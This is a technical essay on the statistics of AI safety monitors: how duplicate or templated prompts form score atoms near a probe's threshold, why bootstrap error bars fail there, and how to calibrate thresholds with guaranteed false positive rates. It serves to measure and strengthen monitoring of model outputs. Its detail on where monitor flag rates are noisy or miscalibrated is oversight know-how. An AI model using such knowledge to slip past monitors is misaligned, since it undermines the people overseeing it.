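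Atoms can arise in several ways:

- **Duplicates.** Users paste the same jailbreak prompt, or a program sends the same request every minute. Identical text produces identical activations, apart from rounding.
- **Templated prompts.** Most language models read from left to right, so prompts with the same opening have the same activations until their first difference. If a probe uses the highest token value and that token lies in the shared opening, all these prompts get the same score. With averaging, their scores differ, but often only slightly.
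- **Whole-number judge scores.** A judge that rates responses from 1 to 10 puts every response on one of ten atoms. Larsen's "partial compliance" label was also an atom.
- **Saturated probabilities.** The logistic function approaches 1 without reaching it, but a computer rounds the result. In bfloat16 the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, so every input with a value above about 6.2 before the logistic function gets a score of exactly 1. In float32 this happens above about 17.3.

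An atom, meaning a single score shared by many responses, causes no trouble if it is away from the threshold. For example, if a judge gives only whole-number scores, a threshold of 6.5 can give a stable flag rate. With a threshold of 7, the flag rate depends on whether the program flags scores above 7 or scores of at least 7, and the two rules differ by the share of responses rated 7. Saturation is also easy to avoid by storing the value before the logistic function and setting the threshold on that scale.

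### What happens to a trained linear classifier

Laber and Qian (2018), in *Generalization error for decision problems*, worked out how an atom affects a linear classifier's error rate. The same steps apply to the flag rate. Let β̂ be the weights learned from m examples and β* the weights that unlimited data would give. We can absorb the threshold into the constant term, so the classifier flags an input x if x·β̂ is greater than 0. The error in the weights shrinks as 1/√m, and √m(β̂ − β*) approaches a normal random vector, Z, whose spread doesn't depend on m.

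Consider first an input with x·β* different from zero. As m grows, the error in the weights eventually becomes too small to change the sign of x·β̂, so the verdict settles. For an input on the boundary, x·β* = 0, and therefore

x·β̂ = x·(β̂ − β*)

Only the error is left. Multiplying it by √m makes it larger without changing its sign, so the verdict depends on the sign of x·√m(β̂ − β*), which approaches the sign of x·Z. Adding up both kinds of input gives the limit:

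R(β̂) → share of inputs with x·β* > 0 + share of inputs with x·β* = 0 and x·Z > 0

Training produces one value of Z, which applies to every input. The first share is a fixed number, but the second depends on Z, so it varies between training sets and does not converge to a fixed value.

If all boundary inputs are identical, x·Z has the same sign for all of them, so either all of them are flagged or none are. If they vary, their effects on the flag rate partly cancel. Suppose the boundary inputs are 10% of the total and consist of ten equally large groups of duplicates whose scores move independently. The standard deviation of the flag rate is then 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5 when all the boundary inputs are identical.

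Laber and Qian distinguish three quantities that people call the error rate of a classifier, and flag rates have the same three versions. Suppose 20% of inputs score clearly above the threshold and an atom of 10% lies on it:

| Quantity | Value for very large m |
|---|---|
| Flag rate of the probe that unlimited data would give | 20%, since a score equal to the threshold passes |
| Flag rate of the probe a team actually trained | 20% or 30%, with equal chance |
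| Average flag rate over many trained probes | 25% |

All three approach the same number unless there is an atom on the boundary, in which case a team has to decide which one it wants to know. Even with an atom, the binomial formula still applies to the probe already in use. Laber and Murphy (2012), in *Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound*, attribute this to the independent test set. Difficulties arise when a team uses the same data to train and test the classifier, or wants to predict what another round of training would produce.

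The derivation assumes a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Laber and Qian report that it extends, with small changes, to other convex losses, including the logistic loss that many probes use. The derivation also assumes that the number of weights stays fixed as m grows, which is far from the situation of a probe with more weights than training examples. The theory does not cover probes with hidden layers. For both kinds of probe, the size of the random part has to be measured by retraining.

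### The simulation

Laber and Qian also simulated the problem, using examples with one number as input. Half of the examples are negative and cluster around 0. The other half are positive and form two clusters, with a share of 1/2 − δ around −2 and 1/2 + δ around 2. Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5. A linear classifier can only divide the line at one cut-off, so it can't separate the middle cluster from both outer ones.

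The parameter δ measures the distance from the degenerate case δ = 0, where positive and negative examples have the same average input, the best least-squares weights are zero, and every input lies exactly on the boundary. For any other δ, the weights are nonzero and, because the inputs have a density, no single score has positive probability.

Laber and Qian drew 125 values of the trained classifier's true error rate at each training set size, from 50 to 50,000 examples. They did the same for a smooth surrogate, which replaces the yes-or-no error with a gradual function of the classifier's output. At δ = 0.25, the surrogate was as steady with 500 training examples as the error rate was with 5,000. At δ = 0.10, it was steadier with 100 examples than the error rate was with 50,000.

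They then shrank δ as 1/√m, so that at 50,000 examples the two positive clusters held about 49.6% and 50.4% of the positive examples. The error rate now varied as much at 50,000 examples as at the smallest sizes, but the surrogate still settled.

This follows from the least-squares formula. With labels coded as −1 and 1, the cut-off equals minus the average label divided by the estimated slope, apart from a term that vanishes. The average label and the slope both shrink as 1/√m, so their ratio doesn't shrink. When the slope equals its average, the cut-off has a standard deviation of about 1.1 at every large training size. If the classifier labels everything above the cut-off positive, a cut-off of 1 gives an error rate of 27%, and a cut-off of −1 gives 73%.

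The surrogate is stable near zero weights because it stops distinguishing better classifiers from worse ones. As the weights approach zero, the gradual function returns about one half for every input, so the surrogate settles near 0.5 whether the classifier is wrong 27% or 73% of the time.

The simulation is also an extreme case, because all the inputs approach the boundary together. The result applies more directly to a probe for a signal that is barely present in the activations. A probe that separates harmful from harmless inputs well has weights far from zero and scores most inputs far from the threshold, so the concern for such a probe is a group of similar inputs near the threshold.

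### Do exact atoms matter if scores are continuous?

Activations are long lists of numbers that vary almost continuously, so exact ties with the threshold seem unlikely to matter in practice. Wei and Nobel (2011) point out in *Discussion of “Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification”* that the probability of landing exactly on the boundary is zero if the inputs have a density, which they consider a reasonable assumption when the data contain some noise. The random term in Laber and Qian's limit then disappears, and the ordinary theory is correct for large enough m.

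"Large enough" may be far larger than any training set a team will ever have. Laber and colleagues address the same objection in medicine, where patients' records contain continuous measurements and a treatment effect of exactly zero is unlikely. They answer that most treatment effects are small compared with the noise in estimating them. Such a small effect can't be distinguished from none, so the estimate behaves much as it would if the effect were zero. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* likewise warns that near the problem point the normal limit exists but describes real samples poorly.

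Moving-parameter analysis is the standard tool for studying this. An ordinary analysis fixes the distance between an input's score and the threshold and lets the sample size m grow, so every nonzero distance eventually becomes large compared with the estimation error. A moving-parameter analysis instead shrinks the distance as 1/√m, which keeps it at the same number of standard errors. The true distance doesn't shrink as a team collects data, but assuming that it does keeps the large-sample formula from leaving out a difficulty the team faces at its actual sample size. When Laber and colleagues plotted the bias of their shrinkage method for 10 and for 100 patients, the two plots looked different on a common scale but almost identical once they measured the treatment effect in standard errors.

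Bühlmann (2011) did the calculation for a single yes-or-no decision, using an example from Bühlmann and Yu's *Analyzing Bagging* (2002). For a probe, suppose an input's score has a standard deviation of κ/√m across training sets and its limiting value is Γ/√m above the threshold. The √m cancels, so the probability of a flag is Φ(Γ/κ) and the variance of the decision is the same at every training size m.

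A cluster of similar inputs behaves the same way if its scores move together and it is narrow compared with the estimation error. The next table compares four cases. In the first three, 10% of inputs lie at or near the threshold and the rest are far away. The narrow cluster is bell-shaped and centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.005. In the last case, all scores are evenly spread with a density of 1. Retraining moves the relevant scores together by 0.02 with 1,000 examples, and this shift halves each time the number of examples quadruples.

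| Training examples | Atom on the threshold | Narrow cluster on the threshold | Atom 0.01 above the threshold | Evenly spread scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| 4,000 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 16,000 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 64,000 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The figures are standard deviations of the flag rate in percentage points. The narrow cluster has a density, so its noise eventually shrinks as 1/√m. But going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples reduces it by only 13%, instead of the 50% that ordinary theory predicts. With the 3,175 examples that Kramár and colleagues used, the cluster would produce a standard deviation of 4.0 points, four-fifths as large as the atom's.

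The comparison depends on the cluster's width. If the scores of the same 10% of inputs had a standard deviation of 0.05, their density at the threshold would be 0.8, and the smooth formula would be nearly right even with 1,000 examples. Inputs near the threshold that have little else in common are also less of a problem. The objection is therefore correct about most borderline inputs, but not about near-duplicates and templated prompts, whose scores are both close together and correlated.

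Some score distributions fall between an ordinary density and an atom. *Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* uses a "margin condition" to control ties between candidate bounds on a treatment effect. The probability that the best candidate lies within a distance h of the next best must be at most a constant times h^α, for some α above zero. For a monitor, the equivalent condition limits the share of inputs that score within h of the threshold. An ordinary density satisfies it with α = 1, and an atom on the threshold doesn't satisfy it for any α. With α = 1/2, scores pile up towards the threshold without forming an atom, and a shared movement of size 1/√m changes the flag rate by about m^(−1/4). Halving the noise would then take 16 times as many training examples instead of four.

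A team with plenty of labelled data can test whether its flag rate changes smoothly, bends or jumps. It can train 20 probes on separate sets of 250 examples and 20 more on separate sets of 1,000, keep the threshold fixed, and compare the standard deviations of the two groups' flag rates. If the rate changes smoothly, the standard deviation should be about half as large for the probes trained on 1,000 examples. With 20 probes in each group, each standard deviation has a relative error of about 16%, which is usually enough to tell a fall of one-half from a fall of one-eighth. Reading the inputs that score closest to the threshold takes less work, and often makes it immediately clear whether they are copies of one another.

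## When the bootstrap gives the wrong error bars

Training 40 probes to see how much a flag rate varies takes time and many labelled examples, so teams often use the bootstrap instead. It draws new samples with replacement from one data set, each as large as the original, and recomputes the flag rate every time. The spread of these values serves as the error bar.

The bootstrap can give the wrong error bars in two ways. A team may want to know how much the flag rate would vary if the probe were retrained, but resample only the test inputs. The error bars then correctly measure the variation from the choice of test inputs, but leave out the variation from retraining. Or the team may resample everything and retrain the probe each time, and still get the wrong spread because the flag rate bends sharply or jumps as the probe changes.

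### Resampling the test inputs

Suppose a fixed probe flags 50 of 1,000 test inputs. Each bootstrap sample then draws 1,000 of these inputs with replacement, and each draw has a 5% chance of picking a flagged one. The resampled rates have a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points, which matches the binomial formula. Laber and Qian note that inference is straightforward for a fixed classification rule. Having many scores exactly at the threshold doesn't cause problems, because each input keeps the same flag in every bootstrap sample.

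If the probe flags none of the 1,000 inputs, every bootstrap sample also has a rate of zero, so the bootstrap interval has no width, although the true rate could be as high as 0.3%. An exact binomial interval avoids this. If an agent produced several rows for each task, the team should resample whole tasks instead of single rows.

Every bootstrap sample draws on the same scores, so the interval doesn't include variation from retraining. For Garg and colleagues' Qwen detector, the bootstrap would give an error bar of about 0.5 points on the false positive rate (FPR), but the rate's standard deviation across training seeds was 1.3 points.

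### Resampling the whole pipeline

To include retraining in the error bars, a team can resample the training examples, train a new probe on each bootstrap sample and recompute the flag rate. But a bootstrap sample contains repeated examples, and many training programs split their data into a training part and a validation part. *Using Machine Learning to Improve Control for Confounding* (2025), a paper on estimating treatment strategies, warns that copies of one example can then fall on both sides of the split. If 20% of a large bootstrap sample goes to validation, about 55% of the validation examples have a copy in the training part. This makes the validation results look too good and affects any choice based on them. Keeping all copies of an example on the same side prevents this.

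The other problem remains even if the program handles copies correctly. Fang and Santos studied a known function φ of a quantity θ that is estimated directly from the data. For example, θ could be the FPRs in two languages, and φ(θ) the higher of the two. Fang and Santos assumed that the error in the estimate of θ is normal in large samples, that the bootstrap works for θ itself, and that φ has a derivative in every direction. Under these conditions, the standard bootstrap works for φ(θ) if and only if φ is fully differentiable at the true θ, meaning that its directional derivative is linear.

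Statisticians already knew of individual examples of the bootstrap failing at a bend. The theorem shows that it fails at every bend of this kind. It also shows that the standard bootstrap is wrong whenever the estimate of φ(θ) has a non-normal error in large samples.

The reason is that the bootstrap starts from the estimated θ, which differs from the true one by an amount of order 1/√n. Let h be this difference multiplied by √n, let G be the normal error of the estimate, and let φ′ be the directional derivative at the true θ. The bootstrap then reproduces the distribution of

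φ′(G + h) − φ′(h)

with h held at whatever value the data happened to produce. If φ′ is linear, h cancels and leaves φ′(G), which is the correct error. If φ′ has a crease, h doesn't cancel, and the error bar depends on chance.

The same expression describes the estimator's error when the true distribution changes by a small amount h/√n, and h makes no difference if the estimator is regular. Fang and Santos therefore conclude that the standard bootstrap works if and only if the estimator is regular, provided the data allow a rich enough set of small changes.

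When the two-language monitor's true FPRs are equal, the higher measured rate is too high by 0.56 points on average. The bootstrap estimates this bias correctly only if the two measured rates are equal. Its estimate falls to 0.20 points if they differ by 1 point, and to 0.05 points if they differ by 2. Averaged over data sets, the estimate is 0.23 points, so subtracting it would remove about two-fifths of the bias. More test inputs reduce the bias and the estimate in the same proportion, so the fraction removed stays the same.

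### One input close to the threshold

Fang and Santos's theorem doesn't cover jumps, because a jump has no finite directional derivative. Bühlmann's *Comment* (2011) works out what the bootstrap does at a jump, using a single yes-or-no decision. Below, n is the number of examples being resampled, which here are the training examples.

As in the earlier moving-parameter analysis, let an input's distance above the threshold shrink as 1/√n, so that it stays at d standard errors. The trained probe's score lands d + Z standard errors above the threshold, where Z is a standard normal draw that depends on the training set. The probe flags the input with probability Φ(d), and the verdict has variance

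Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d))

This is at most 1/4, reached at d = 0, and it doesn't depend on n.

The bootstrap doesn't know d. It starts from the trained probe's score, at d + Z, and adds a second normal error of the same size. The share of bootstrap probes that flag the input is therefore Φ(d + Z), and the bootstrap's variance estimate is

Φ(d + Z)(1 − Φ(d + Z))

At d = 0, the share is Φ(Z). Because Φ is the cumulative distribution function of Z, the share is a uniform random number U between 0 and 1. The variance estimate is U(1 − U), which can fall anywhere from 0 to 1/4. Its average is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, two-thirds of the true value of 1/4.

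If 10% of all inputs share a single score at the threshold, the flag rate has a true standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The bootstrap's estimate of that standard deviation averages 3.9 points and is below 2.5 in about 13% of training sets. More training data doesn't make such low estimates less common.

The bootstrap can also err in the other direction. Averaging Bühlmann's expression over Z for other values of d gives:

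| Distance from the threshold, d (standard errors) | True variance of the verdict | Average bootstrap estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

For inputs two or three standard errors from the threshold, the bootstrap overstates the noise, because the trained probe sometimes puts them much closer to the threshold than they really are. If inputs are spread evenly around the threshold and their scores move independently, the overestimates and underestimates cancel exactly. This agrees with Fang and Santos's result, since an even spread gives a smooth flag rate. The errors don't cancel for a cluster of near-duplicates, because they all lie at about the same distance from the threshold.

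Bühlmann's main use for the bootstrap here is to average its verdicts, a technique called bagging, which makes the decision itself more stable.

### How far the coverage falls

An interval's coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. In experiments first presented in 2008, Laber and Murphy measured the coverage of several intervals for a classifier's error rate when there is too little data for a separate test set. They used eight real and four simulated data sets, with 1,000 repetitions on each. In each repetition, they drew 30 examples, fitted a linear classifier by least squares, and computed the intervals from the same examples. They then measured the true error rate on the remaining data, or on 5,000 new examples if the data were simulated.

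| Interval | Data sets with at least 95% coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile bootstrap | 3 of 12 | 40.6% | 42 |
| Corrected bootstrap | 3 of 12 | 71.7% | 42 |
| Normal approximation, bootstrap | 4 of 12 | 63.1% | 32 |
| Normal approximation, cross-validation | 9 of 12 | 75.3% | 45 |
| Laber and Murphy's bound | 12 of 12 | 96.1% | 52 |

The quantile bootstrap's coverage fell when the sample grew from 30 to 50 examples, from 40.6% to 7.2% on a heart disease data set and from 47.8% to 17.2% on a spam data set. This suggests that the intervals were in the wrong place, since a shortage of data alone would have mattered less with 50 examples than with 30.

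Laber and Murphy's own method considers every classifier that fits the training data nearly as well as the chosen one, and bootstraps the largest gap among them between error on the sample and true error. A tuning constant sets how close the fit must be. If only the chosen classifier qualifies, the method is similar to the quantile bootstrap, and if all classifiers qualify, the bound can be too loose to use. In the results, reliable coverage comes with wide intervals, and an error rate known only to within a range of 52 points is of little use to anyone deciding whether to deploy a monitor.

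Overfitting and the boundary effect probably both contribute to the bootstrap's poor coverage in these experiments, and the table can't show how much each matters. A classifier usually makes fewer errors on its own training data than on new data, so an interval computed from training data tends to be too low. Wei and Nobel attribute most of the poor coverage in their own simulations to upper limits that were too small, and name overfitting as a likely cause. They also describe Laber and Murphy's finding that replacing the yes-or-no error with a smooth function could improve the bootstrap's coverage, which is evidence for the boundary effect.

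### The adaptive interval

Laber and Murphy's later method, in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification* (2011), widens the bootstrap interval only on account of points near the boundary. It has four steps:

1. For each training example, test whether its distance from the boundary could be zero, given the uncertainty in the weights. Examples for which zero is plausible count as near.
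2. For the far examples, use the verdicts of the trained classifier.
3. For the near examples, try all possible linear classifiers and find the largest and smallest difference between their error on the sample and their true error.
4. Bootstrap the resulting upper and lower bounds, and build the interval from them.

The bootstrap works for the bounds because they are the largest and smallest values over a fixed set of classifiers, so they aren't sensitive to where the trained boundary lies. As n grows, the cut-off in the first step must shrink toward zero, but more slowly than the standard error, so that examples truly on the boundary continue to count as near while all others eventually count as far.

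If no examples are near the boundary, the interval is the same as the standard bootstrap interval. Otherwise it contains the standard one. Asymptotically, its coverage is at least 95% even if examples have a positive probability of lying exactly on the boundary, and exactly 95% if that probability is zero.

Wei and Nobel object that the adaptive interval applies only to linear classifiers trained by minimising a convex loss, which excludes nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees. They also say that it can't handle data with many features, where searching all linear classifiers would make the interval uselessly wide. Finally, they object that the theory can't fully explain why the adaptive interval does better than the standard bootstrap in small samples, because it implies that the standard bootstrap is also correct in large samples if the inputs have a density. One obvious reason is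 that the adaptive interval is wider.

Their simulations support this. On four data sets with few features and 30 training examples, standard bootstrap intervals had coverage of 80% to 87% and widths of 14 to 27 points. A simplified adaptive interval, which tried only 500 random classifiers, had coverage of 96% to 100% and widths of 29 to 52 points. Wei and Nobel's modification, which tries only classifiers trained on subsets of the data, had coverage of 95% or 96% and widths of 26 to 36 points.

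Three other data sets had 50 to 60 features, more than the 30 training examples. On these, the standard bootstrap's upper limit was above the true error in only 2% to 8% of repetitions, and on average the limit was 9 to 12 points too low. This result is more relevant to safety monitors because probes often have more weights than training examples. It is also a strong reason to keep a separate test set, since a probe that fits its training data perfectly gives the bootstrap almost no errors to resample.

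In *Comment on "Adaptive Confidence Intervals for the Test Error in Classification"*, Goldberg and Kosorok (2011) changed the classifier instead of the confidence interval. They proposed a family of adaptive classifiers whose test error varies less when points lie on the boundary.

### Smaller resamples

The standard bootstrap fails near the threshold because the trained probe's own error is as large as the errors the bootstrap adds. Training the bootstrap probes on fewer examples makes the added errors larger, so the trained probe's own error matters less. The m-out-of-n bootstrap does this by drawing m examples from n, with m much smaller than n. Statisticians call it subsampling if they draw without replacement.

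For an input exactly on the threshold, the share of resampled probes that flag it becomes Φ(Z√(m/n)), which approaches one-half as m/n shrinks. The average variance estimate then approaches the true value of 0.25:

| Resample size as a share of n | Average variance estimate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.167 |
| 50% | 0.196 |
| 10% | 0.236 |
| 1% | 0.248 |

But small resamples also make other inputs look borderline. For an input two standard errors from the threshold, resamples of 10% of the data give an average variance estimate of about 0.19, while the true variance is 0.02.

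Dalitz and Lögler (2024), in *moonboot*, describe how to get a confidence interval this way:

1. Compute the statistic on all n observations.
2. Draw m observations without replacement and recompute the statistic. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
3. Subtract the full-data value from each result and multiply by a scaling factor for m. For a statistic whose error shrinks as 1/√n, this factor is √m.
4. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, divide them by the scaling factor for n, and subtract both from the full-data value to get the two ends of the interval.

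The resample size m must grow with the sample size n, but slowly enough that m/n shrinks to zero. Subsampling, which draws without replacement, requires only that the scaled error converge to some limiting distribution, which needn't be normal. Drawing with replacement requires further conditions, partly because repeated observations may distort the statistic.

The scaling factor is hard to get right for monitors. The factor √n is correct at a bend, but at a jump the error doesn't shrink, so no growing factor is correct and the theory behind the interval doesn't apply. A team that resampled 10% of its data and rescaled the result as though the flag rate were smooth would estimate the 5-point standard deviation from an atom as about 1.6 points. Estimating the factor from how the variance changes with m didn't work reliably either. Dalitz and Lögler found no set of subsample sizes that did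 equally well in all their examples, and they advise supplying the correct factor if one knows it.

The choice of m also matters. One method computes the interval for many values of m and uses the region where the interval's endpoints change least. Another, by Bickel and Sakov, resamples at sizes n, 0.75n, 0.75²n and so on, and uses the size at which two successive resampling distributions are most alike.

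Even a good choice of m reduces accuracy. For smooth statistics, the standard bootstrap's coverage error shrinks as 1/√n, whereas in one theoretical example the error from subsampling shrank only as 1/∛n. With 1,000 observations, these factors are about 0.03 and 0.10, ignoring constants. Dalitz and Lögler therefore prefer the standard bootstrap wherever it is consistent. Small resamples also change the problem for probes, because a probe with 4,096 weights trained on 300 examples may behave quite differently from one trained on 3,000, beyond being noisier.

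Bühlmann suggests splitting the data instead. A team trains the probe on a random half and tests it on the other, where the number of errors follows a binomial distribution exactly. Since the result depends on the split, the team repeats this with 100 to 500 random splits. To test a claimed error rate, the team can double the median p-value across splits. The rates that the test does not reject form a confidence interval. This works even when the probe has more weights than there are examples. However, every probe trains on only half the data, and the doubling makes the interval wider than necessary.

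### Projection intervals and estimated derivatives

A projection interval contains every value of the metric that is compatible with a confidence region for the regular quantities the metric depends on. This avoids bootstrapping the irregular metric itself.

Suppose the two-language monitor has measured FPRs of 5.6% and 4.8%, each with a standard error of 1 point. A 97.5% interval for each rate extends 2.24 points on either side, giving 3.4% to 7.8% and 2.6% to 7.0%. The probability that both intervals contain their true rates is at least 95%. When they do, the higher true rate lies between the larger lower end, 3.4%, and the larger upper end, 7.8%. This interval is valid whether or not the true rates are equal, and it is only a little wider than the ordinary 95% interval of 3.6% to 7.6%.

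For a retrained probe, Laber and Qian start with a confidence region for the weights. They compute an ordinary interval for the error rate at each set of weights in the region, then combine the intervals. The combined interval can be extremely wide, and it gets wider as the number of weights grows. With 4,096 weights, a joint 97.5% region allows any one input's score to move by about 65 standard errors, compared with about 2 for an interval on that score alone. Laber and Qian reduce the width by letting the weights vary only for inputs near the boundary, as in the adaptive interval, but the method still needs enough examples to estimate the uncertainty in all the weights.

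Fang and Santos's own repair keeps the bootstrap for the regular quantities and replaces only the part that fails. For the two-language monitor, the steps are:

1. Resample the inputs in each language and record how far each resampled rate is from the measured one.
2. Choose a cut-off for the gap between the measured rates. It must shrink to zero as the data grow, but more slowly than 1/√n.
3. If the measured gap exceeds the cut-off, keep only the deviations of the higher rate. Otherwise, treat the rates as equal and keep the larger of the two deviations in each resample.
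4. Use the quantiles of these deviations to build the interval.

The measured rates, 5.6% and 4.8%, differ by less than the 2-point cut-off, so the method treats the true rates as equal. In 95% of resamples, the larger of the two deviations from the measured rates is between −1.00 and 2.24 points. Subtracting these limits from 5.6% gives an interval of 3.4% to 6.6%. The interval extends further down than up because, when two true rates are equal, the higher measured rate is usually an overestimate.

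This interval is a point narrower than the projection interval, but it depends on the cut-off. If the true rates differ by 2 points and the method still treats them as equal, the upper end is only one standard error above the estimate when it should be about two. Fang and Santos note that methods of this kind have displaced subsampling and the m-out-of-n bootstrap in the part of economics that studies inequalities between averages. The method requires a directional derivative, so it can correct the error bars where the function bends but not where it jumps.

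### Choosing a winner

The same bend appears when a team tests two probes and deploys the one that scores higher. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares repairs for this problem in commercial experiments, where a firm tests several treatments and adopts the one with the best average result. The paper separates three quantities, which can be illustrated with probes. Suppose probe A's true catch rate is 60% of attacks and probe B's is 58%, but in a test A catches 59% and B catches 61%, so the team deploys B.

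- The estimate for B is 3 points above B's true rate. This matters for predicting how the deployed probe will do.
- It is 1 point above the true rate of the best probe.
- The team loses 2 points by deploying B instead of A, a loss called regret.

The first quantity always equals the sum of the other two, and a correction aimed at one may do badly on another.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with 20 to 100 participants, running each set-up 20,000 times. No method was best throughout. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the treatments were equal. It picks the winner on one half of the data, estimates its value on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates. The uncorrected estimate did best when one treatment was much better, and resampling methods often had the lowest mean squared error when the difference was moderate. Picking the treatment with the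 highest result gave the lowest regret, because it uses all the data to make the choice.

The m-out-of-n bootstrap depended heavily on m, systematically correcting too much or too little at different values. The simulations used m = N^0.45 and m = N^0.95, which for 100 participants means resamples of 7 and 79. Combining a projection interval with the distribution of results given which treatment won was more stable, but the intervals were too wide.

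Berman and colleagues propose a different interval, made up of the candidate values for the best average that pass a test. For each value, they calculate how much less likely the data become if that value is true, and reject it if the drop exceeds a critical level. The correct level depends on whether the two averages are equal, so they first test for a tie. In their simulations, the method reached its stated coverage in every scenario. A mistake in the tie test does limited damage because it changes only the critical level, whereas in Fang and Santos's method it changes the whole resampling distribution.

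The first test often makes such mistakes. Its recommended cut-off is √(log log n), where n is the size of the smaller group. The cut-off is 1.17 for 50 participants and only 1.62 for a million. If the test measures the difference between averages in standard errors, it misses a true tie about 24% of the time with 50 participants per group and 11% of the time with a million. The guarantee also applies to any fixed difference as n grows, so it doesn't establish how the interval performs when the difference is about as small as the noise. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that tuned methods of this kind have this limitation.

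### Matching the resampling to the variation

A bootstrap error bar includes only the sources of variation that the team allows to vary between resamples. To measure several sources together, the team has to resample or repeat all the steps that produce them in each round.

| Source of variation | What to resample or repeat | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| New test inputs, fixed probe and threshold | The saved flags, drawing whole tasks if a task has several rows | Intervals are unreliable with very few flags |
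| Inference, responses or judging on the same prompts | Rerun the varying step several times for each prompt | A single run can't show this noise separately |
| Training seed | Retrain with new seeds on the same examples | A few seeds give only a rough standard deviation |
| New training examples | Resample the examples, keep copies on one side of any split, and retrain | Wrong for clusters near the threshold; use separate training sets if there is enough data |
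| New calibration set | Resample the calibration inputs and reset the threshold each time | Can fail if the threshold maximises accuracy |
| Highest rate among several groups | Resample within each group, then use a projection interval or an estimated derivative | Extra width, or dependence on a cut-off |
| Choice of the best probe | Repeat the choice in every resample, and estimate the winner's performance on separate data | The standard bootstrap is wrong when the best probes are nearly tied |

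## Thresholds estimated from calibration data

Most monitors get their threshold from data. A team picks a target false positive rate (FPR), α, scores m held-out harmless inputs, and sets the threshold so that a fraction α of them score above it. A different calibration set would give a slightly different threshold. Because the monitor applies the same threshold to every input, an error in the threshold shifts every score's distance from it by the same amount.

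### From the threshold to the error rates

Let t be the threshold that would give an FPR of exactly α on an unlimited supply of harmless inputs, and let f0(t) and f1(t) be the densities of harmless and harmful scores at t.

In a calibration set, the share of inputs above t follows the binomial formula, so it misses α by a random amount e with variance α(1−α)/m. If the share is too high by e, the team has to raise the threshold until it has passed that many extra inputs. A band of width d holds a share f0(t)·d of the harmless inputs, so the threshold must rise by e/f0(t). This gives

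variance of the threshold ≈ α(1−α)/(m·f0(t)²)

The threshold is therefore less certain when the density of harmless scores near it is low. With α = 1% and m = 1,000, the threshold's standard deviation is 0.006 if f0(t) = 0.5 and 0.031 if f0(t) = 0.1.

The true FPR changes by f0(t) times the movement of the threshold, so the density cancels:

variance of the realised FPR ≈ α(1−α)/m

Where harmless scores are sparse, the threshold moves further but crosses no more of them. Crowding at the boundary, which matters so much when a shift has a fixed size, makes no difference to the FPR here. It still matters for the true positive rate (TPR), which changes by f1(t) times the same movement:

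standard deviation of the TPR ≈ (f1(t)/f0(t)) × standard deviation of the FPR

For α = 1% and m = 1,000, the realised FPR has a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, almost a third of the target. The FPR would lie between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of calibration sets. If harmful scores are ten times as dense as harmless ones at the threshold, the TPR has a standard deviation of 3.1 points.

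The ratio f1(t)/f0(t) is also the slope of the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR. For most useful monitors the curve is steepest at low FPRs. The next table uses normally distributed scores with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.975 and 1,000 calibration inputs:

| Target FPR | TPR | Density ratio | Standard deviation of FPR (points) | Standard deviation of TPR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
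| 10% | 93% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 5% | 87% | 2.0 | 0.69 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 67% | 13.6 | 0.31 | 4.3 |

A stricter FPR target makes the FPR steadier in absolute terms but the TPR much noisier. This is one reason to distrust the TPR at a single low FPR, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Testing 10,000 harmful inputs would measure the TPR in the last row to within about half a point, but only for the threshold the team happened to get. The 4.3 points of noise in the TPR from estimating the threshold would remain until the team collected more harmless calibration data.

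These formulas work only if the score density is fairly even near the threshold and at least ten or so calibration inputs score above it. With fewer, the threshold depends on a handful of extreme scores, and exact calculations are safer.

### A guarantee from ranked scores

A threshold chosen to hold the false positive rate (FPR) on calibration data to α will have a true FPR above α about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 examples, about half of them harmless. In each data set, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the harmless examples. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Choosing the threshold by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

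Their remedy is to aim lower by a calculated margin. It works for any classifier that produces a score:

1. Set aside m harmless inputs that play no part in training, and score them.
2. Sort the scores and consider using the r-th highest as the threshold.
3. Calculate the chance that the true FPR exceeds α. This happens only if fewer than r of the m scores lie above t, and the number above t is binomial with m draws and probability α.
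4. Use the largest r for which this chance is at most δ, for example 5%.

The calculation uses only ranks, so the shape of the score distribution doesn't matter. The strictest choice is r = 1, the highest calibration score. It fails if all m scores lie below t, which has probability (1−α)^m. Setting this to at most δ gives the smallest usable calibration set:

m ≥ log δ/log(1−α)

For 95% confidence, a 10% target needs 29 independent harmless inputs, a 5% target needs 59, a 1% target needs 299 and a 0.1% target needs 2,995. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that this minimum applies only to the inputs set aside, not to the training data.

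Meeting the minimum makes a threshold possible but not a good one. The average FPR at the r-th highest score is r/(m+1), which is well below the target when m is small. For a 1% target and the same normal scores as above:

| Calibration inputs | Rank used as threshold | Average FPR | TPR at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1st | 0.33% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 5th | 0.50% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 84th | 0.84% | 65% |

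Without the guarantee, a threshold set exactly at the 1% limit would have a TPR of 67%. With 1,000 inputs, a team gives up about nine points of TPR for a 95% chance of staying within that limit.

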